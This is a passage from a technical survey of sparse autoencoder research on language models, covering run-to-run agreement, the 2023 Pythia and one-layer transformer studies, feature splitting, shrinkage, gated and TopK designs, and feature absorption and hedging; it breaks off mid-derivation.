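Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs as a standard test of sparse autoencoders. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosines between paired latents. They support this recommendation with a theorem on when only one dictionary can fit the data. The theorem assumes that every data point is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary, and that no two different combinations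 of at most k of its directions give the same sum (the spark condition). With enough varied data, any two such dictionaries that rebuild every point exactly are the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions.

The amount of data in the theorem is enormous. For n features it is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features with three active, that is

3 × 560² = 940,800

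data points, while the matching experiment used 50,000. For Conjecture's 512 features, with five active, it is about 4 × 10²³. Autoencoders also never rebuild a language model's activations exactly. The theorem explains why agreement is possible, but it does not guarantee that two autoencoders that agree on a language model are right.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an example with many correct solutions. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in random directions and 20 in a single plane. Any vector in a plane is a combination of two others, so the 20 features break the spark condition. The 80 random features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the planted directions almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs recovered similar planes. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that several solutions fit the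 data equally well.

Song and colleagues found another case in which agreement between runs understates recovery. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the dictionaries scored 0.95 when matched to the planted features but only 0.77 when matched to each other. Each dictionary had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs ended up with different ones.

With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Even these scores overstate the autoencoder's performance. A near-identical run on 20-dimensional data scored 0.74 and 0.62, but by a rough calculation, random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.67 and 0.52, because in so few dimensions some planted feature is always fairly close to any given direction.

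Chance also affects Song and colleagues' comparison of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and a TopK autoencoder, which has no penalty and instead keeps only the k most active latents on each input. On 16 planted features in eight dimensions, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 for recovery and the L1 autoencoder scored 0.63. Random directions would score about 0.6, so the L1 autoencoder had recovered almost nothing. Conjecture had succeeded with the same penalty, but Song and colleagues drew the planted amounts from a normal distribution, so half were negative, and a latent with a ReLU can't represent a negative amount.

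On language models, the evidence about these two designs conflicts. Song and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders agreed better, scoring 0.82 on Pythia-160M against 0.47 for the L1 version. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who counted 81% of latents as stable with L1 and 52% with TopK at similar sparsity, though the L1 version reconstructed the activations less well. Dead latents probably explain part of the conflict. They match only by chance, which lowers the average score, and they were common in the L1 autoencoders that Song and colleagues trained, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that gives dead latents a new direction to learn.

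Optimising for agreement alone is risky. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each design, but they also warn that a TopK autoencoder with too small a k can be consistent yet incomplete. In their TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active and 0.51 for the rarest. Discarding every latent that fails to recur would therefore remove many of the rare ones, including some that are real.

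Agreement between seeds detects one failure that interpretability scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of latents that recurred from seed to seed fell sharply, but some latents still received high scores for their explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) likewise reports broadly similar quality scores for random and trained networks.

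## September and October 2023: two papers on trained language models

In the autumn of 2023, two teams published full papers on sparse autoencoders trained on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) extended the work on Pythia that the project had been posting since the summer. On 4 October, Bricken and colleagues followed with Anthropic's study of a much smaller network. Neither team had a list of its network's features to check results against, so both needed another way to judge success.

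| | Pythia study (September) | One-layer study (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | a transformer with one layer |
| Activations | mostly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 MLP neurons |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors |
| Latents per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder | one shared matrix | separate matrices |
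| Dead latents | left dead | restarted during training |

### Interpretability scores on Pythia

The autoencoder that Cunningham and colleagues trained uses a single matrix M for both of its steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

The encoder and decoder share a matrix, so each latent writes along the same direction that it reads. The researchers expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that defines it. Sharing the matrix also halves memory use and leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

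"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" used OpenAI's automated method, as the project had in July. The method scores a latent by how well GPT-4's explanation of it predicts its activations. In each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, the paper compared 150 latents with the same number of the stream's own axes, random directions, and directions from PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). The latents scored much higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage.

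The scores are modest. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33 (parts of names), −0.11 (actions), 0.55 (the letter W), 0.57 (the number 5) and 0.19 (legal terms).

Two checks support the comparison. The method normally mixes pieces of text that strongly activate a latent with random ones, which makes high activations easy to guess. With random text alone, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored highest, especially in the early layers. The team also worried that a latent has an unfair advantage because it is active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active on half of all possible inputs. Limiting PCA and ICA to the autoencoder's number of active directions per input narrowed the gap only slightly.

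The advantage may have shrunk with depth because autoencoders work less well in later layers, or because the scoring method does. Latents near the output are often easiest to understand from the tokens they make more likely, but the scoring method did not show GPT-4 those tokens. For example, one latent in the last layer has a direction whose most favoured tokens are all forms of the closing parenthesis. The scoring method could easily miss this clear meaning.

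Dictionaries with half as many latents as dimensions had scores about as high as those of much larger dictionaries, so the scores can't show that the network has more features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately.

### Locating the latents behind a known task

A high score means that a model can predict when a latent is active, but the network might still not use that latent. To test whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues chose indirect object identification, a task that other researchers had already studied. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob".

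They ran Pythia-410M on a second sentence with a different name in place of Bob, such as Vanessa, and recorded the latents' activations at layer 11. They then ran it on the original sentence and, at each token, changed a chosen set F of latents to their recorded values:

x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here cⱼ is latent j's activation on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation on the second one, and fⱼ is its direction. If F contains the latents that carry the name, the model should now predict "Vanessa". The team used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions still were from its predictions for the second sentence.

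An existing search algorithm ranked the latents by how much changing them reduced this divergence on 50 examples. The team then changed the latents in that order and did the same with PCA directions. For any divergence the autoencoder could reach, the latents required fewer and smaller changes than the PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity.

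Sparser dictionaries also levelled off at a higher divergence, because they reconstruct the activations less accurately and changing latents cannot transfer information that the dictionary leaves out. PCA has no such limit, since all its directions together reproduce the vector exactly. But it is a weak baseline here, because its directions must be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions. The test shows that a few latents carry most of the relevant information, but a different sparse dictionary might have done equally well.

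The missing information also matters outside this task. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a large drop in performance.

The method worked poorly on MLPs. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score. Many died even with no L1 penalty, and Cunningham and colleagues blamed training, in which latents easily get stuck where they are hardly ever active. This explanation differs from the one for Conjecture's planted data, where dead latents were a sign that the dictionary was larger than the number of features. By that rule, these MLPs would have fewer features than neurons.

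### A one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose about the simplest language model that still had neurons to explain, a transformer with one attention block and one MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, far more than so small a model needs, because they thought long training might give cleaner features. Because the model has only one layer, the MLP's output goes almost directly to the prediction, so they could use a latent's direction to calculate which tokens the latent makes more or less likely.

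For "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders of many sizes, from 512 latents to 131,072, each on just over 8 billion activation vectors with no repeats. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were active on none of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups out of the analysis.

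### The Arabic-script latent

The most detailed example is a latent that responds to text in Arabic script. A program can recognise Arabic characters from their codes, so the team had something close to ground-truth labels for this latent.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic's share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text, including five examples of the prefix "al-" in a random sample, and another latent was active on each of those examples. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score.

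To test the latent's causal effect, the team removed its contribution from the MLP's activations. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting punctuation shared with other scripts. The team also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the latent at its highest recorded value. The model switched to producing Arabic script.

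No single neuron responds to Arabic the way the latent does. The team searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single such example. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative.

Finally, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, and a new autoencoder on its activations. The second dictionary had an Arabic latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent in the first. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This test is stronger than comparing two autoencoders trained on one network, because the networks differed too. But both networks learned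 from the same text, so matching latents could reflect patterns in the text that neither network uses. The causal tests help rule this out, since the autoencoder's training doesn't use information about how activations affect the output.

Comparing the latents' effects between the two models was harder. One pair of latents, one from each model, responds to "pone", the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both strongly favour only one token, the full stop that comes next. Their effects on the other tokens appear to be the interference that superposition predicts, which differs between models.

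### Human ratings

The team had picked the Arabic latent and a few others because they were easy to test. To assess more typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a mixture of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Polysemantic neurons can look simple from their strongest activations alone, so Jermyn saw examples from the whole activation range, which the team had divided into 11 intervals. The score, out of 14, combined Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. Over 412 intervals, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

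A single rater who is also an author provides limited evidence, and that rater may have recognised the latents because they are active so rarely. Even so, the bias would have to be strong to produce a gap of 12 points out of 14.

Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude was given an explanation of a latent and had to distinguish the tokens that the latent makes more likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons, though the median score was even higher for a transformer with shuffled weights.

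The latents did not account for everything the MLP does. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions from the latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. This measure tends to give high scores because 0% means a model with no working MLP, and the team noted that a transformer trained with a small MLP can reach similarly high percentages.

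### What the toy experiments contributed

Both autoencoders have the same basic form as Conjecture's, with one hidden ReLU layer, an L1 penalty, and directions of fixed length. Cunningham and colleagues cited the synthetic result and Wright and Ma's textbook as their reason to expect that an L1 penalty can recover a network's features. Both teams summed the penalty over the latents, which avoided the mistake of averaging it that had weakened the penalty in large dictionaries.

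Anthropic added the extra bias after the autoencoder failed a toy test. When the data contained a constant offset, the autoencoder did not show the "bounce" at the true number of features, probably because the latents had to rebuild the offset for every data point. An offset of length 3 would add as much as 3 to each point's L1 penalty, compared with 2.5 for all the active features in a typical point of Conjecture's data. The extra bias lets the autoencoder subtract the offset first. This matters for real MLPs with a ReLU because their activations are never negative, so their average is well away from zero.

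At least seven of the authors worked on toy problems or small digit classifiers, mostly to find a measure of whether dictionary learning had succeeded. They did not find one that carried over to language models, but the tests with known features led to several improvements in the algorithm, which is presumably why the team called those tests crucial to its early progress.

Other choices came from work on the language model. More training data made the latents seem sharper. The team also reset dead latents at four points in training, pointing each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Peigné had done something similar with synthetic data, initializing a whole autoencoder from data points.

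The two teams disagreed about whether the encoder and decoder should share one matrix. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions tilted away from each other. Suppose, for example, that two features lie 20 degrees apart and only the first is active, at strength 1. If the encoder uses the features' own directions, the second latent receives cos 20°, or 0.94. A bias of −0.94 would silence it, but would also reduce its activation to 0.06 when only its own feature is active at strength 1. A separate encoder can remove the false signal by giving the second latent a direction perpendicular to the first feature. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper that the median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues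 themselves found that separate matrices kept more latents alive in MLPs.

### Who influenced whom

The debt to Conjecture is clearest in the Pythia study. Sharkey supervised the project, and the paper describes the 2022 report as its motivation.

Bricken and colleagues presented their work as a parallel investigation. They credited Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several. Their statement of contributions also records that Bricken first implemented autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. Hume's comment shows that Anthropic was already training such autoencoders in December 2022, so the company did not get the idea from the published report. But it was still weighing them against classical algorithms in May 2023, and a public success on planted data may have helped persuade it to choose autoencoders.

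In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey estimated that it had probably brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey also described the two 2023 papers as parallel works that used the report's method or a slight modification of it. Another commenter had taken the report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, but withdrew the claim when Sharkey pointed to the dates.

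Anthropic described its work less carefully in its publicity than in its paper. In an information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic states that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning to show how AI models work inside. Arora and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to word vectors in 2016, and Yun and colleagues to a transformer in 2021. Bricken and colleagues cited both in Anthropic's paper. The claim is easier to defend for the scale and detail of Anthropic's work than for the method.

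The two papers used different networks, layers and code, so a bug or a peculiarity of one model cannot explain why both found latents easier to interpret than neurons. But both rely on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so their agreement does not test it.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues had suggested training networks without superposition instead of disentangling features afterwards. Bricken and colleagues abandoned this approach after experiments in which Brian Chen trained models whose neurons typically activated one at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

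Chen explained the result using a toy example with one neuron and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, all four are equally common, and each is followed by a different token. The neuron is either on or off, and the model must predict the next token from that alone. The model's loss is cross-entropy, the same loss language models train on, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

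Suppose the neuron is on only for A. When it is on, the model is certain and the loss is 0. When it is off, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average is

(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off:

(1/2) × ln 2 + (1/2) × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training will favour the polysemantic neuron because it has a lower loss than a neuron reserved for one feature. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a neuron reserved for one of many features is usually off, so it carries less.

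If the model instead minimised the squared error of its four predicted probabilities, the error would be (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/2 for the first arrangement and also 1/2 for the second, so training would not favour mixing features. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues argued that this lets a sparsity penalty keep their latents from becoming polysemantic in the same way.

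The example also depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the network could represent A, B and C with one neuron each and D with no active neuron, which would bring the loss to zero. The example therefore shows that sparse activity alone does not produce neurons with single meanings, but it does not show that a network with plenty of neurons would mix features.

### How the standard of success changed

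On synthetic data, an autoencoder succeeded if its dictionary contained a close match for every planted direction. Cunningham and colleagues stated the same aim for language models. They assumed that the network has true feature directions and wanted a latent near each one. They could not measure this in their experiments on Pythia, because nobody knows the directions.

Bricken and colleagues set a different standard: people should be able to interpret when a latent is active, its effects on the rest of the network should fit that interpretation, and the latents together should explain much of what the layer does. The researchers took no position on whether the network is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

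The new standard tests whether a network uses the directions, which planted data left out, but it is otherwise easier to meet. For example, the L1 penalty favours a single latent when the red and green arrows always occur together. That latent fails the old standard because it matches neither planted direction. It meets the new one because a person could easily describe when it is active, removing it would remove the effects of both colours, and it would reconstruct the pair perfectly. This may be good enough for predicting or steering the network on similar data, but not for making a complete list of the network's features, the safety goal that both teams had taken from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

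### Feature splitting

The new standard is also little help in choosing a dictionary's size. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters in base64 text, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They looked like a malfunction at first because each responded to only some base64 text. The letter and digit latents predict much the same tokens, except that the digit latent makes another digit less likely. This makes sense because the software that divides text into tokens would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The split therefore reflects a real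 difference in what the model should predict.

Other splits are harder to judge. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The network might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the L1 penalty pushing the autoencoder to combine them because one active latent is sparser than two. Bricken and colleagues thought that the network was at least partly responsible. If the network only added the effects of "the" and "physics", it could favour words that follow "the" and words common in physics, but it could not predict more sharply which words follow "the" in physics. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still leaves open whether a split reflects structure in the model or improves the autoencoder's objective without recovering more features.

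One would expect splitting if a network's features come in families with similar directions. Suppose two features lie 20 degrees apart and never occur together. One latent halfway between them reconstructs either, at strength 1, with a squared error of sin² 10°, or 0.03. Leaving out an unrelated feature of the same strength gives an error of up to 1. A small dictionary should therefore cover both similar features with one latent and use its other latents for unrelated features, while a larger dictionary has enough latents to separate them.

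Conjecture's planted data had no such families. Its random directions were nearly perpendicular, so no latent could cover two features well. Extra latents had nothing to refine, which is why the true number of features stood out. *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged the same picture, with directions spreading out to avoid interference. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this picture missed something crucial. They suspected that real features cluster mainly because those with similar effects on the output need similar directions.

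"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that a large enough dictionary would find, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. In that case the exact size matters less than it had seemed to, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a useful coarse view. But the paper also considered the possibility that some features form a continuous range. No number of latents would then be correct, because adding more would keep reducing the error. For example, if directions are spread evenly along a 90-degree arc and one latent is active at a time, a single latent in the middle leaves a squared error of up to 0.5. Three evenly spaced latents reduce the maximum to 0.07, and nine reduce it to 0.008.

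As Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 penalty in their Pythia experiments, accuracy changed smoothly with the number of active latents, with no sudden bend to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, though they thought confirming it would need many more experiments.

### The search for canonical units

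In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey and Nanda, tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones. If so, dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same thing at different levels of detail. The researchers called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

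To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it increases the error, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice, and the latent should replace its counterparts instead. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified each latent by its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller dictionary, and counted it as novel if that was below 0.7. This rule predicts the effect on the error fairly well.

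Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts is only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller autoencoder's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. The team repeated the process through four doublings, up to 12,288 latents, and found novel latents each time. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, and splitting alone cannot explain what larger dictionaries add.

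Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger autoencoder had combined them rather than split one. Leask and colleagues illustrated this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and uses only one, so it is sparser without representing any new colour or shape.

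To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of ordinary autoencoders of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest ordinary counterparts made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

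This is good evidence that large dictionaries have internal structure, but weaker evidence that their latents are not atomic. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes them. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough.

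Even with better scores, a meta-SAE could split a direction that the network treats as one unit. If features with similar effects have similar directions, a network could have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to its features for scientists and for Germany. Its direction would then be partly a sum of theirs, and the meta-SAE would split it. Determining whether the network treats the direction as one unit or as a combination requires evidence about how later layers use it.

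Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They concluded that researchers are unlikely to find them by making dictionaries larger, and advised trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task.

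## Features that occur together: what correlation, hierarchy and the L1 penalty do

The features in Conjecture's synthetic data were nearly independent, and its measure of recovery did not account for how strongly the latents activated. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when features occur together, or how the L1 penalty distorts activations. From 2024, researchers built new synthetic data to study these questions.

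### Activations that are too small

With an L1 penalty, an autoencoder gets a lower loss by representing a feature too weakly than by representing it correctly. By the calculation used earlier for the diagonal plots, the best activation for a feature of strength a is a − λ/2. For a = 2 and λ = 1, that is 1.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 1.75. The correct activation has no error but a penalty of 2. Researchers call this effect shrinkage or feature suppression. It reduces every activation by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength and the weakest disappear.

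The effect was small on the 2022 synthetic data. For the penalties that worked, λ/2 was between about 0.008 and 0.075, while the average feature had a strength of 0.5.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found a larger effect in Pythia-70M. They trained autoencoders on each layer's residual stream, with a penalty equivalent to a λ of about 1. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the original vectors. Shrinkage may not explain all of this, because features missing from the dictionary also shorten a reconstruction.

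To repair a trained autoencoder, they froze its encoder, multiplied each latent's activation by a learned factor, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. Retraining the encoder this way made the latents far less sparse. The repair cut the squared error by 9% and removed 24% of the increase in perplexity that the reconstructions caused.

Multiplying by a constant factor cannot undo shrinkage exactly, because the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount. For λ = 1, strengths of 2 and 1 shrink to 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by 4/3 restores the first but raises the second only to 0.67. Rescaling also cannot recover features that the encoder no longer detects. Wright and Sharkey also found that frequent latents needed larger factors, which the formula does not predict.

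Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the encoder itself. An ordinary encoder uses one number to decide both whether a latent is active and how strongly. A gated encoder computes two, a gate g and a magnitude m:

c = ReLU(m) if g > 0, and c = 0 otherwise

The penalty applies only to ReLU(g), so it no longer pulls the magnitude down. However, the on-off switch provides no useful gradient for training the gate. The loss therefore also includes the error from rebuilding x with ReLU(g) in place of c, using a frozen copy of the decoder, and this term trains the gate. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the full loss.

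According to the conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the gated design solves shrinkage at typical settings in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also needs half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. But the gate trains much like an ordinary L1 autoencoder, so it should still miss features weaker than about λ/2.

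TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so they should not shrink activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fixing the decoder and searching for the non-negative activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's own activations for autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not for TopK autoencoders. Correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so the L1 version must have had other disadvantages. Avoiding shrinkage is still a reason to use TopK, and it is the reason given in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026).

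A fixed k is awkward when inputs contain different numbers of features, as they did in Conjecture's data. BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest activations across a batch so that k latents are active per input on average. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent its own threshold and set any activation below it to zero.

All these designs still favour using few latents, which causes a different problem when features occur together.

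### Merging features into one latent

The L1 penalty favours merging two features that always occur together into a single latent, because this lowers the total activation. For two perpendicular features at strength 1, the total falls from 2 to √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41.

Merging increases reconstruction error if one of the features also appears alone. If a dictionary contains the first feature's direction and the merged direction, the merged latent leaves a squared error of about 0.5 when the second feature appears alone. For λ = 0.1, this dictionary has a lower loss than one with both true directions only if the second feature appears alone less than about 12% as often as it appears with the first.

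An autoencoder with a third latent can avoid this problem by keeping both true directions and adding the merged one, which reduces the L1 penalty whenever the two features occur together. On Conjecture's data, this could reduce the total penalty by almost nothing, since a typical pair occurred together in only about one data point in 10,000.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Demian Till's argument that autoencoders might merge features. They trained a small network like those of Elhage and colleagues, then trained autoencoders on its hidden vectors. Greenblatt had suggested this kind of test to Conjecture in 2022.

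The network had two hidden dimensions and four features in two sets, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each set. The network stored the features as a cross, with the members of each set in opposite directions, but the autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents a pair such as "red triangle". In five runs on inputs whose two features always had equal strength, only one autoencoder found any of the true features. When the strengths were independent, nearly every autoencoder learned the four pairs.

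A commenter objected that the diagonals were the right answer for the first dataset, and Anders agreed. When the two strengths are equal, every hidden vector lies on a diagonal, and the data contain nothing to distinguish the original features. With independent strengths, the vectors fill a square, but the penalty is still lower with the diagonals. A short calculation gives an average total activation of 1 with the true features and about 0.94 with the diagonals.

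The penalty does not explain every failure, though. In another experiment, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the penalty was now lower for the true features (about 0.63) than for the diagonals (about 0.77), but the autoencoders still did not find the true features reliably. Till suggested that training was getting stuck because the model had so few dimensions.

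Logan Smith pointed out that Conjecture's much larger toy experiment had reached full recovery. Anders asked in reply whether anyone had tried a few features that are strongly correlated with one another and almost never appear with others, since a score averaged over all features could hide how well those few are recovered. The 2022 experiments could not test this because their features were nearly independent.

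In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) came closer to the test Anders wanted. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, as Conjecture had, but put them in 12 groups to make them correlated. The paper gives three active features per data point in one place and 36 in another, so the strength of the correlation is unclear. The team trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the data. Depending on the run, about 5 or 15 latents in each autoencoder closely matched a latent in the other but resembled no planted feature. That is a small share of 512, but it confirms that two runs can learn the same wrong direction.

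### Feature absorption

The incentive to merge two features is strongest when one never appears without the other. Such pairs are common in language. For example, a feature for the word "short" never appears without the feature for words that start with S. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on data built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and each of the other three on 5%. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only when the parent was active, while keeping its overall frequency at 5%.

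The parent's latent kept the correct direction but stopped responding when the child was present. The child's latent learned the sum of the two directions. The other two latents were still correct.

| Input | Correct latents | Latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent at 1 | parent at 1 |
| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | parent at 1, child at 1 | child at 1.41 |
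| Average total activation for the pair | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions rebuild every input exactly, so even a tiny L1 penalty gives the wrong one a lower loss. Superposition doesn't cause this, since the features are perpendicular and there is a latent for each. The MMCS overstates the quality of the result. The dictionary scores (1 + 0.71 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.93, although the parent's latent is inactive on a fifth of the inputs that contain its feature.

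A companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, contrasts absorption with ordinary feature splitting. When a latent for words that start with L splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, both are easy to understand. Absorption instead leaves one latent for words that start with L, with unexplained exceptions, and another for "lion" that also contains the direction for starting with L.

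To look for absorption in language models, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues needed a feature they could label, so they chose the first letter of a word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled activation vectors. A latent in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for that word was active instead.

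The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, removing this latent harmed the answer far more than removing any other. This harm disappeared if they first removed the S component from the latent's direction. This is good evidence that the model used the parent feature on "short" and that the autoencoder had moved it into the wrong latent.

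"A Is for Absorption" reported absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and some trained for the paper on Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it also occurred in TopK autoencoders. The evidence covers only features for first letters, but the measure was conservative because it counted only cases in which the main latents were inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect.

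The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 may be an earlier case, since it did not activate on the prefix "al-", where another latent did. Such gaps matter for safety because a latent that seems to detect deception could have exceptions nobody has noticed.

### Feature hedging

Wider dictionaries have more absorption, but narrow ones can mix correlated features in a single latent, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by representing one feature well and a correlated one slightly.

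The smallest example has two perpendicular features and one latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the latent learned the first mixed with some of the second.

The reason is visible in one of the cases for which they plotted the loss. The parent is alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. Let the latent's direction be at an angle θ from the parent's, towards the child's. Ignoring biases and the penalty, the average squared error is

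0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

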